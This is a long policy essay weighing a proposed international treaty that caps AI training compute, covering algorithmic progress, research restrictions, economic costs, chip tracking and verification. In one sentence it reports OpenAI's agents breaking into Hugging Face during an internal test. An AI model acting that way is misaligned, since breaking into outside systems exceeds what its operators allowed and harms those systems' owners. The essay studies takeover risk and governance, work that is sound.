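In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high rates. Scher removed them, and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at sixteenfold. The critic withdrew that claim but still expected the method to overstate progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were similar. Scher expected that by September 2026, matching one DeepSeek model would take about a twentieth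 of its compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth.

Unlike the low rates, the high ones measure what Scher calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls once one developer has reached it. Later developers know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

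A rule against takeover has to prevent new abilities, but distillation mostly spreads existing ones. The sixteenfold and sixtyfold rates therefore suggest how soon a run of 10^24 FLOP might match today's best models. The argument for a margin depends on such a run surpassing those models, and the rates are much weaker evidence of how soon that could happen.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found another reason to expect slower progress under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small models with and without the innovations of the past decade. Most innovations helped by less than a factor of two. The transformer changed how quickly models improved with scale, but none of the later innovations they tested did. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and about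 one twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level.

If the biggest efficiency gains grow with scale, some of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than new ideas, and a cap would slow it. Epoch AI calculates that results from Gundlach and colleagues imply an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, MIRI's cap would permit the equivalent of only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10^18 FLOP, so the results beyond that are extrapolated. Models also improved a lot in the year before Epoch AI's article, without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better training data is a more likely explanation, and a compute cap would do less to slow improvements in data.

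Progress of several-fold a year is well supported, but any more exact figure is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's 80% interval for all training, including post-training, is two- to fiftyfold. Over two years, progress within that interval would make MIRI's cap equivalent to anywhere from 4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the scale of DeepSeek-V3, to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the estimate for Grok 4.

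### Gains after the first training run

Users and developers can also improve a model without another large training run, for example by giving it better tools or letting it reason longer before answering. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training improvement can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the compute, and that the first reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to those from about ten times the training compute.

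A cap should therefore take into account what a model will be able to do after years of such improvements, as well as what it can do when its training ends. If later work typically adds the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, it covers one of the 2.7 powers of ten between MIRI's cap and Grok 4.

However, the strongest models have the most to gain, and the draft treaty lets people keep using them. It limits how much post-training anyone can do on them, but its list of approved methods covers only those that change a model's parameters. The draft explicitly excludes prompting, the instructions a user writes for the model. A company could write better instructions for a model of Grok 4's size, connect it to better tools and let it reason for longer, while the law stopped a rival from training a model a hundred times smaller. These gains are therefore a stronger argument for monitoring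 how people use old models than for forbidding modest new ones.

Scher and colleagues worry most about a sudden discovery that makes much better use of inference or of small amounts of further training. They write that if progress were exactly threefold every year, governments would have plenty of time to see the agreement becoming unstable.

### Models that could help to build their successors

In late 2025, MIRI had only anecdotal evidence that models were speeding up research inside AI companies. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is better evidence but still uncertain. If the best models can nearly do research on their own, one more model at the same scale with slightly better methods might be able to. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before that happens, and a cap at the frontier would leave little room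 for error.

Automated researchers might also defeat a cap without more compute, by finding better methods. Whether they could depends on the returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling all the research ever done on AI methods also doubles the methods' efficiency. If returns are above 1, each improvement helps the AI researchers find the next one faster and progress accelerates by itself, while below 1 progress slows.

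Existing estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks many of them are too low because they assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year. But they also ignore the possibility that better methods pay off only in larger training runs, which would make the estimates too high. The article tentatively concludes that limited compute would prevent runaway progress, but it still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. That much progress would make a run at MIRI's cap equivalent to one of 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. No margin that MIRI has proposed is large enough to cover it.

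The danger in that scenario comes from running models, which the cap does not limit and inspectors would find harder to police than training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't capable enough for this to matter much. If METR is right about Anthropic, that judgment is now out of date, and a treaty would need to control some uses of old models from the start.

### Restricting research as well

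Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, conclude that a cap alone would fail, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters as methods improved. They would therefore restrict research too, though they concede that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

The draft treaty covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered machines and on better AI chips or ways of making them. The treaty's agency would class each topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue work on controlled topics under monitoring, but nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish research on banned ones. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

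The list of approved methods connects these rules to the cap. It would consist mostly of techniques that existed before the treaty. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the training code, it would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research. The list would also slow progress after a secret discovery, because developers couldn't use the discovery in a supervised run.

Scher and colleagues raise most of the objections to this plan themselves. They hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI but admit that they must be fairly broad within it. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a more efficient way to train a model of proteins may also work for a language model. Safety research poses the same problem, since understanding a model better may also show people how to improve it. Anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery would have to report it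 and keep it secret.

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this secrecy is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also cite export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. That example is less encouraging because the government relaxed those rules, and restrictions on AI research might need to last for decades.

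Enforcement would depend on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Governments would interview former AI researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in some organisations and reward whistleblowers. These measures could probably uncover a large project, but Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

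If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small secret groups are less of a threat, because an idea that helps only in very large runs is hard to discover or test without many chips. Inspectors can monitor those chips.

That reassurance doesn't apply to AI that needs little compute. People learn from far less data than current models do, so much more efficient methods may exist. Researchers might find them by copying the structure of the brain or by an approach unrelated to today's models. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly so that the agency can restrict such work, but they say the agreement wouldn't survive if one of these approaches succeeded. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much, because a dangerous system might then need less compute than any limit governments could enforce.

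### What compute measures well

Compute is a proxy, and how well it works depends on what it is used for. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Heim and Jaime Sevilla call training compute the best available proxy. It can be measured in advance, and it rises with cost, so a rule based on compute mostly affects rich companies.

Heim and his co-authors add that the link between training compute and ability has weakened. Developers now get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer, training it on data that other models wrote, and updating it often. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, but advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability over time, because better methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

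MIRI acknowledges the weaknesses of using a compute cap to keep out dangerous abilities, citing Hooker's 2024 work on the uncertain relationship between compute and risk, gains after pre-training and the difficulty of counting operations consistently. It argues that compute tracks ability better when the law also restricts research into better methods. If that restriction works, a fixed number of FLOP corresponds roughly to a fixed level of ability, but otherwise MIRI's cap has the defect that Heim and his co-authors describe.

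Distillation creates another gap. The draft counts operations that adjust a model's parameters, which seems to leave out the compute an older model uses to write training data for the new one. Someone could use a legal model of Grok 4's size to prepare excellent data for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and only that run would count toward the limit.

### Why the old models stay legal

The draft treaty would ban training a model with as much compute as GPT-4 but allow people to use Grok 4, which took 25 times as much compute to train. This looks odd if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities out of the world, since the banned model would probably be weaker than the permitted one.

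MIRI doesn't consider the existing models dangerous and wants people to keep the benefits of using them. People already have experience with those models, but a new model trained with similar computing power might have unfamiliar abilities because its developer used better methods. The cap makes it less likely that such a model will be more capable than any people have experience with.

The level of the cap also depends on its purpose. MIRI notes that someone worried about unemployment might want a cap low enough that nobody could ever train a better model than those that already exist. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, so it sees staying below the frontier only as a precaution.

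### Freezing at the frontier instead

Governments could set the cap at the size of the largest training run so far. Compared with MIRI's lower limits, this would forbid far fewer projects, and inspectors would have larger clusters to look for. Developers could also replace an old model with a safer one of similar ability, which MIRI's limits would mostly prevent.

Even with compute capped, AI systems could become more capable as algorithms improve. If the danger threshold is around 10^32 FLOP, give or take three powers of ten, as guessed earlier, two years of tenfold annual progress under a cap at Grok 4's scale would carry about a 10% chance of crossing it. Under MIRI's cap, the same progress would allow the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP, a scale developers have already passed without an AI takeover.

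A cap set at the frontier could immediately permit a new kind of system. If governments had capped training at the size of GPT-4.5, a developer could have used GPT-5's more efficient methods at that scale. The absence of a catastrophe from either model would not have shown that this combination was safe.

The most promising freeze would therefore cover training methods as well as scale. Inspectors would approve a run at the frontier only if the developer used techniques already used at that scale, so the new model would probably resemble one already in use. MIRI's list of approved methods could serve this purpose. If the list works perfectly, setting the cap as far below the frontier as MIRI proposes adds little safety and blocks many useful models. The extra margin matters when inspectors miss a new technique or a developer secretly exceeds the limit. A developer who exceeded MIRI's cap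 tenfold would still be far below Grok 4's scale, but exceeding a frontier cap tenfold would put the run well beyond any with a published compute estimate.

How long the margin lasts depends on how well the research restrictions work. An M-fold margin lasts log M / log g years if progress is g-fold a year. MIRI's 500-fold margin, measured against Grok 4, would last less than three years at tenfold progress and about 15 years if restrictions cut progress to 1.5-fold. To make it last 30 years without lowering the cap, governments would have to hold progress to about 23% a year. Epoch AI thinks the current rate is probably between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

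## What would a low limit cost in forgone benefits?

MIRI's cap leaves a wide margin for better methods and secret overruns, so it would block useful models as well as dangerous ones. Opponents object that the cap would certainly sacrifice the useful models' benefits to prevent a danger that is only conjectural. If the danger threshold turns out to be decades away, or if no AI system ever tries to take control, governments would have held back medical, scientific and economic progress for everyone alive and gained nothing.

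The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, now warns about delay too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because it treats not building it as safe.

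The forgone benefits are less certain than the objection suggests, though. A cap would certainly prevent somewhat better models in the next few years, but a cure for ageing is about as speculative as an AI takeover and would probably need AI of similar power. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same worlds where it raises living standards enormously. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that capable should expect to lose fairly little from a cap.

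### Benefits lost, delayed and kept

If a cure arrives ten years late, humanity still gets it, but people who die in the meantime never benefit. About 620 million people would die in those ten years at today's rate, though only the deaths that new AI models would have prevented count against the cap. Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach patients worldwide. Most of the lives at stake in his argument therefore depend on superintelligence, which MIRI wants to prevent.

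A delay could also become permanent. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build ASI safely, potentially for decades. Bostrom worries that a pause might never end, because people who postpone ASI once may postpone it again when the new date arrives. Even without such procrastination, the officials in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

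The draft treaty would preserve many present benefits, since people could keep using existing models and the agency could exempt medical systems and self-driving cars. Some of the best-measured benefits came from models small enough to be legal under the cap. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. The assistant used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of the cap. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time, but the model behind ChatGPT then probably took two or three times as much compute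 to train as the cap allows.

The most striking results of 2026 came from newer models. OpenAI's chief scientist credits them with groundbreaking mathematics, and Anthropic's staff said that one made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is the staff's own impression, and it concerns AI research, the work that supporters of a cap least want to speed up. Neither company publishes its training compute, but the newer models almost certainly exceeded the cap many times over.

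Under a cap, people could still use existing models but would lose whatever their successors might have added. Existing models also have a lot of unused potential, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, most of the value of today's models is still to come. The loss in the first years of a halt would therefore be smaller than it looks, but it would grow as people ran out of new uses for the old models.

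### Growth against extinction

Jones weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. He imagines that people can run advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption per person by a fraction g and carries a chance δ of ending humanity. They should continue as long as

v < g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, counted in years' worth of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the long-run American growth rate. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, g/δ is 10 and running the AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5 and people should never start.

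As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures risk aversion. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, but when γ is 2 or more, satisfaction can't exceed a fixed limit, however rich people become.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
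|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

In this simple model, the discount rate and the size of the population don't affect these answers because they scale the gain and the loss equally. The answers do depend heavily on the level of risk. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", yet the choice between them determines whether people with γ of 1 should run AI for 40 years or not at all.

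With risk aversion of γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that no combination of growth and yearly risk justifies a total chance of extinction above about 5%. Scher and colleagues use 10%, which exceeds that limit. So higher incomes alone are a weak reason to take a gamble of that size, unless people are much less risk-averse than γ = 2 implies. But Jones finds that much larger risks can become acceptable if AI lengthens lives, because the benefits of longer life don't lose their value the way extra income does.

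Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, leave extinction aside and ask how quickly an economy should adopt a fast-improving technology that may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Each year without harm lowers the estimated probability that the technology is harmful. For example, suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that any harm would appear at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without harm, their estimate should have fallen to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too fast.

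They also find that if the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. More powerful technology does more damage, and when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses little of it. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is too promising to delay.

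This model gives weaker support for a training cap. It assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, and that people learn about the harms at the same rate no matter how few industries adopt it. If people learn mainly by using AI, slow adoption delays that learning. MIRI's treaty also differs from slow adoption because it restricts training and leaves most use alone.

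### What one person should accept

Bostrom considers how long people now alive can expect to live. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it when

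(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A temporary cap would only postpone the benefit, so a person should accept less risk to avoid it. Let E be the person's remaining life expectancy, L the life expectancy once the benefit has arrived, and T the length of the delay in years. Suppose the chance of dying is the same every year until then, that waiting would remove the AI risk completely, and that the person cares only about living longer. The largest extra chance of catastrophe worth accepting to avoid the delay is then

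x = (1 − e^(−T/E)) × (1 − E/L)

The first factor is the chance of dying during the wait. The second is the share of the new life expectancy that the benefit adds.

| Benefit | 40 years left, benefit 1 year sooner | 40 years left, 10 years sooner | 10 years left, 1 year sooner | 10 years left, 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years of life | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Twenty more years | 0.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% | 42% |
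| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 2.4% | 21% | 9.4% | 63% |

So a person with 40 years left should accept about a 1% chance of catastrophe to get a treatment ten years sooner if it would add two years to their life. An uncertain benefit counts in proportion, so a 10% chance of twenty more years is worth the same as two certain years. The rough guess given earlier was a 4% chance that the next tenfold increase in training compute crosses the danger threshold. If every crossing were fatal, this person should accept that increase to get a treatment a decade sooner if it would add twenty years, but not if it would add two.

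People with little time left should accept much more risk. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a government giving extra weight to the worst-off should also hurry. But a person's beliefs about the danger can matter more than their age. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

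### How long to wait for safety

Waiting is more attractive if safety research reduces the danger in the meantime. The table shows the delays Bostrom calculates if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In the second column, people value each future year 3% less than the one before. In the third, life after superintelligence is also twice as good. In the fourth, people are also risk-averse about how long they live.

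| Risk if launched now | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Also risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay in the second column because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life more than that of the next few decades. With no safety progress, a 3% discount rate cuts the 97% limit to about 44%.

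The best delay depends mostly on the level of risk and the speed of safety research. If the risk is 99% and research removes only 1% of it a year, the best delay is 35.5 years without discounting and 97 years with the 3% discount rate. So someone who agrees with MIRI's leadership that the chance of extinction is above 90% could accept Bostrom's way of counting and still want a halt lasting generations.

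Bostrom would usually put the pause later than MIRI would. He recommends moving quickly to human-level AI, then pausing for months or a few years before general use, because researchers would learn most from the real system. His model assumes that a system can do no harm until its owners launch it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If developers must build a system past the danger threshold to study it, his pause would begin after the point MIRI fears.

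### People who don't exist yet

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. In the online discussion of the paper, he says he wouldn't endorse this view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be part of a more complex one. A critic there objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

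Adding up years of life also gives strange results for people alive today. If superintelligence were certain to kill 96% of them and give the rest 1,400 years each, their average remaining life would be 56 years, more than the 40 they have now. Building it would therefore be the better choice under Bostrom's simplest model, but not under his later versions, which include discounting and risk aversion.

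*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule that shows most clearly how much difference future people make. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the AI risk by more than the other risks they face in that year. A person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so they should stop waiting once a year of research cuts the AI risk by less than about 2.5 percentage points. Humanity's chance of extinction from some other cause might be 0.1% in that year, so someone who cares about humanity's survival should wait until a year of research cuts the AI risk by less than 0.1 points.

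Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and expects selfish people to accept higher risks. But if humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would take away only a hundred-thousandth of its future. Someone who valued all those years equally should accept no more than a 0.001% extra chance of extinction to avoid the delay. Most people care about their children and about humanity continuing, but not equally about everyone who might ever live, so their answer probably lies between Bostrom's and this one.

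### The cost to companies and customers

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates how much customers would lose from a much shorter delay. It models a company that divides its growing computing capacity between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. The model's inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

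In one version of Gan's plan, the company first devotes all its capacity to safety research, then develops its models as quickly as it would have without the delay. Capacity quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity to repeat the research that would have taken half. It can use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the inputs suggest. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything from the first two years. If the research is as productive as the inputs suggest, they lose 4.1% under the version of the plan with the smallest loss.

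These are small losses for such a large reduction in risk, but every important input is somebody's judgment. MIRI's halt has no date for resuming and could last much longer than Gan's. It wouldn't interrupt services, though, because companies could use their research chips to run existing models. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 45% of its capacity for customers, and the value of its services rises with the square root of the customers' share. If customers got all the capacity, the services would at first be worth about 49% more. Customers would lose out later, when better models would otherwise have replaced the old ones.

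Companies that sell access to existing models might do quite well for a while. Investors who have paid for future models would fare much worse, as would chipmakers if demand for training chips collapsed. Customers could also lose from weaker competition, because nobody could lawfully train a rival to the best existing models. Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would increase conflict.

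### The power needed to enforce it

Some opponents worry more about the enforcers' power than about the economic loss. Bostrom warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. MIRI's draft gives some reason for concern because it would monitor former AI researchers, ban the teaching of some subjects and set up a council that the United States and China would control.

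Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current path carries more of this risk. They expect that governments could use more capable AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state repression, which could concentrate power to an extreme degree.

Their answer is more convincing about chips than about research. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and inspectors can check a data centre without watching ordinary people. Restricting research requires governments to watch people and ideas, and the treaty would need those restrictions for as long as the halt lasted. The cap would also leave existing models in use, including by governments that already want them for surveillance, so it would prevent only the additional power that stronger models would bring.

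Bostrom is relatively favorable to a different kind of pause, in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no inspectors and is unlikely to become permanent. But it ends when a competitor catches up, and he estimates that the leader is ahead by only a few months.

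## What happens if some countries or developers do not sign?

A company that pauses alone loses its lead within months, and a cap that only some governments accept has the same weakness. The cap stops the developers who were willing to stop and leaves the lead to the others. The first system past the danger threshold might then come from a more reckless developer, and the countries that signed would have given up the benefits of stronger AI without escaping the danger.

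Scher and colleagues expect an American halt to last six months before China catches up. In November 2025 they estimated that a joint halt by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the point where the leaders had stopped. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to ASI.

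The six-month figure still looks about right, or slightly low. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said in his November 2026 essay that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mowshowitz thinks the real lead is larger, especially if it is measured by how soon Chinese companies could push well past today's best models. He has a point, because followers catch up partly by copying, and if the leaders stopped, followers would soon have nothing left to copy. The estimate of a couple of years is less certain, because it concerns countries that have had little reason to race so far, and a halt by the two leaders would give them one.

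### Why a lower cap is harder to police

An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 operations. A run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 32 chips for a year, or about 400 for a month. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 16,000 chips for a year. At 2025 prices, 32 H100s cost about $1 million and 16,000 cost about $500 million. Enforcing MIRI's cap would therefore mean finding a few servers, rather than the large data centres that a cap at Grok 4's scale would target.

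However, a developer who trained a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP today would break the law without building anything that MIRI considers dangerous. A violator would need more than 16,000 chip-years to go beyond the frontier with current methods, whatever the legal limit was. So a low cap creates many small violations that inspectors will miss, but it doesn't make large ones harder to find and may make them easier to find. Under a cap at Grok 4's scale, inspectors would have to tell a legal run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP from an illegal one of 6 × 10^26, whereas under MIRI's cap any large training run without an exemption would be illegal.

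That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to run for a year to match what a training run of each size can produce today.

| Years of progress | 10^24 FLOP today, threefold a year | 10^24 FLOP today, tenfold a year | 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, threefold a year | 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
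| 2 | 4 | under 1 | 1,800 | 160 |
| 4 | under 1 | under 1 | 200 | 2 |

If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could, after about six years, match Grok 4's training run in a year. With tenfold annual gains, they could do so after about three years. Any dangerous run slightly beyond that scale would soon be possible too, which is why the draft treaty restricts research.

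Developers might also split a large run across many small sites. A thousand legal clusters of 16 chips have 16,000 chips in total, enough for a run of Grok 4's size in a year if the sites could work together efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run would produce. He concedes that a competent adversary might hide the traffic.

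### Finding the chips

Under Articles V to VII of the draft treaty, governments would first locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Owners would then move their chips to declared facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues reject the easier plan of monitoring only new chips. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, there could still be enough unmonitored old chips for a dangerous training run. They also reject a voluntary scheme, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

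Tracking new chips should be much easier. Miotti notes in Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

Chips acquired before an agreement are the hardest to account for. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave no sales records, and that governments which expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. Some chips are in military data centres, which no government will readily open to a rival. Even a government that had declared all its chips would have to convince others that it had no more.

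Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Some of these controls already exist, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such rules depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer passes it on through a third country, and prevent banned customers from renting equivalent computing power. The rules do not give officials these abilities.

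### Who can be forced to comply

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. This is more plausible for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Many countries have uranium, but a government cut off from a handful of companies would need many years to make advanced chips.

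If sanctions failed, Article XII would allow stronger measures against a forbidden project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Scher, includes destroying infrastructure among the possible responses. Yudkowsky was blunter in his earlier *TIME* article, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Military force has an uneven record of stopping weapons programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to put far more into a secret weapons programme. Bombing a data centre might not change a government's ambitions either, but the government could not easily replace the lost chips. Nobody could safely bomb one in a country with nuclear weapons, though, since the resulting war might kill more people than most of the AI disasters under discussion.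 A coalition could therefore probably suppress a project in a small state, but it has no comparable option if the United States or China refuses to sign. This is why Scher and colleagues build the agreement around those two governments.

### Can inspectors verify a limit?

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a government might need to prove to others, including how a developer trained a model, what safety tests it ran and with what results, how people use the model, and how much computing capacity is involved. Verifying a cap requires proof of fewer of these claims than verifying a conditional policy does, because inspectors mainly have to know where the chips are and how much training the chips do, and don't have to agree on what a test result means. MIRI's restrictions on research are much harder to verify.

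*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds considerable agreement on the basic steps. Seven would keep a register of where chips are, six would track chip production, and only two would cap it. One of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Ben Harack and colleagues, also calls for inspections of chip factories.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of them at once. They concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the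 devices.

Their study covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips, so it is much more relevant to enforcing a cap near the frontier, or detecting a large breakout, than to catching a 32-chip violation of MIRI's cap. Until the devices exist, inspectors would have to rely more on physical access, which governments are less likely to accept. Barnett describes a last resort in which governments that distrust the monitoring would switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm the shutdown. Owners could then no longer run existing models, which MIRI's plan is meant to allow.

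The Berkeley group's hardwired pause would reduce this problem by having factories make chips that can only run approved models. Inspectors would then need to check the chips' design once instead of watching their use for decades. The professors writing in Mint say that one of ASML's most advanced machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German company, so inspectors would have few suppliers to watch. They add that anyone using the old chips for a forbidden frontier run would have to deceive the world for as long as the run lasted. This is a good argument about large runs, but it is weaker in the first years of a pause, when the old chips are still plentiful.

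The professors also argue that the pause could last because governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a state that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of later cooperation. For example, if a year of cooperation is worth one unit to a government, and it values each year 10% less than the one before, then cooperation in all later years is worth nine units, and cheating is worthwhile only if it brings more than nine. This reasoning works for ordinary advantages in trade or military technology. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would not fear later punishment. To be deterred, it would have to believe that it might lose control of the system or that others would catch it in time.

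### Breakout and idle chips

A government might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and training a model as quickly as possible. The table shows how long this breakout would take with different numbers of H100s.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 1.6 years | 2 months | 6 days |
| Ten times larger | 16 years | 1.6 years | 2 months |
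| A hundred times larger | 160 years | 16 years | 1.6 years |

A country with a million chips could thus complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about two months. The treaty's other members would know immediately that something was wrong, because their inspectors would have been sent home, but they would have little time to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal still keeps the chips, and they are optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

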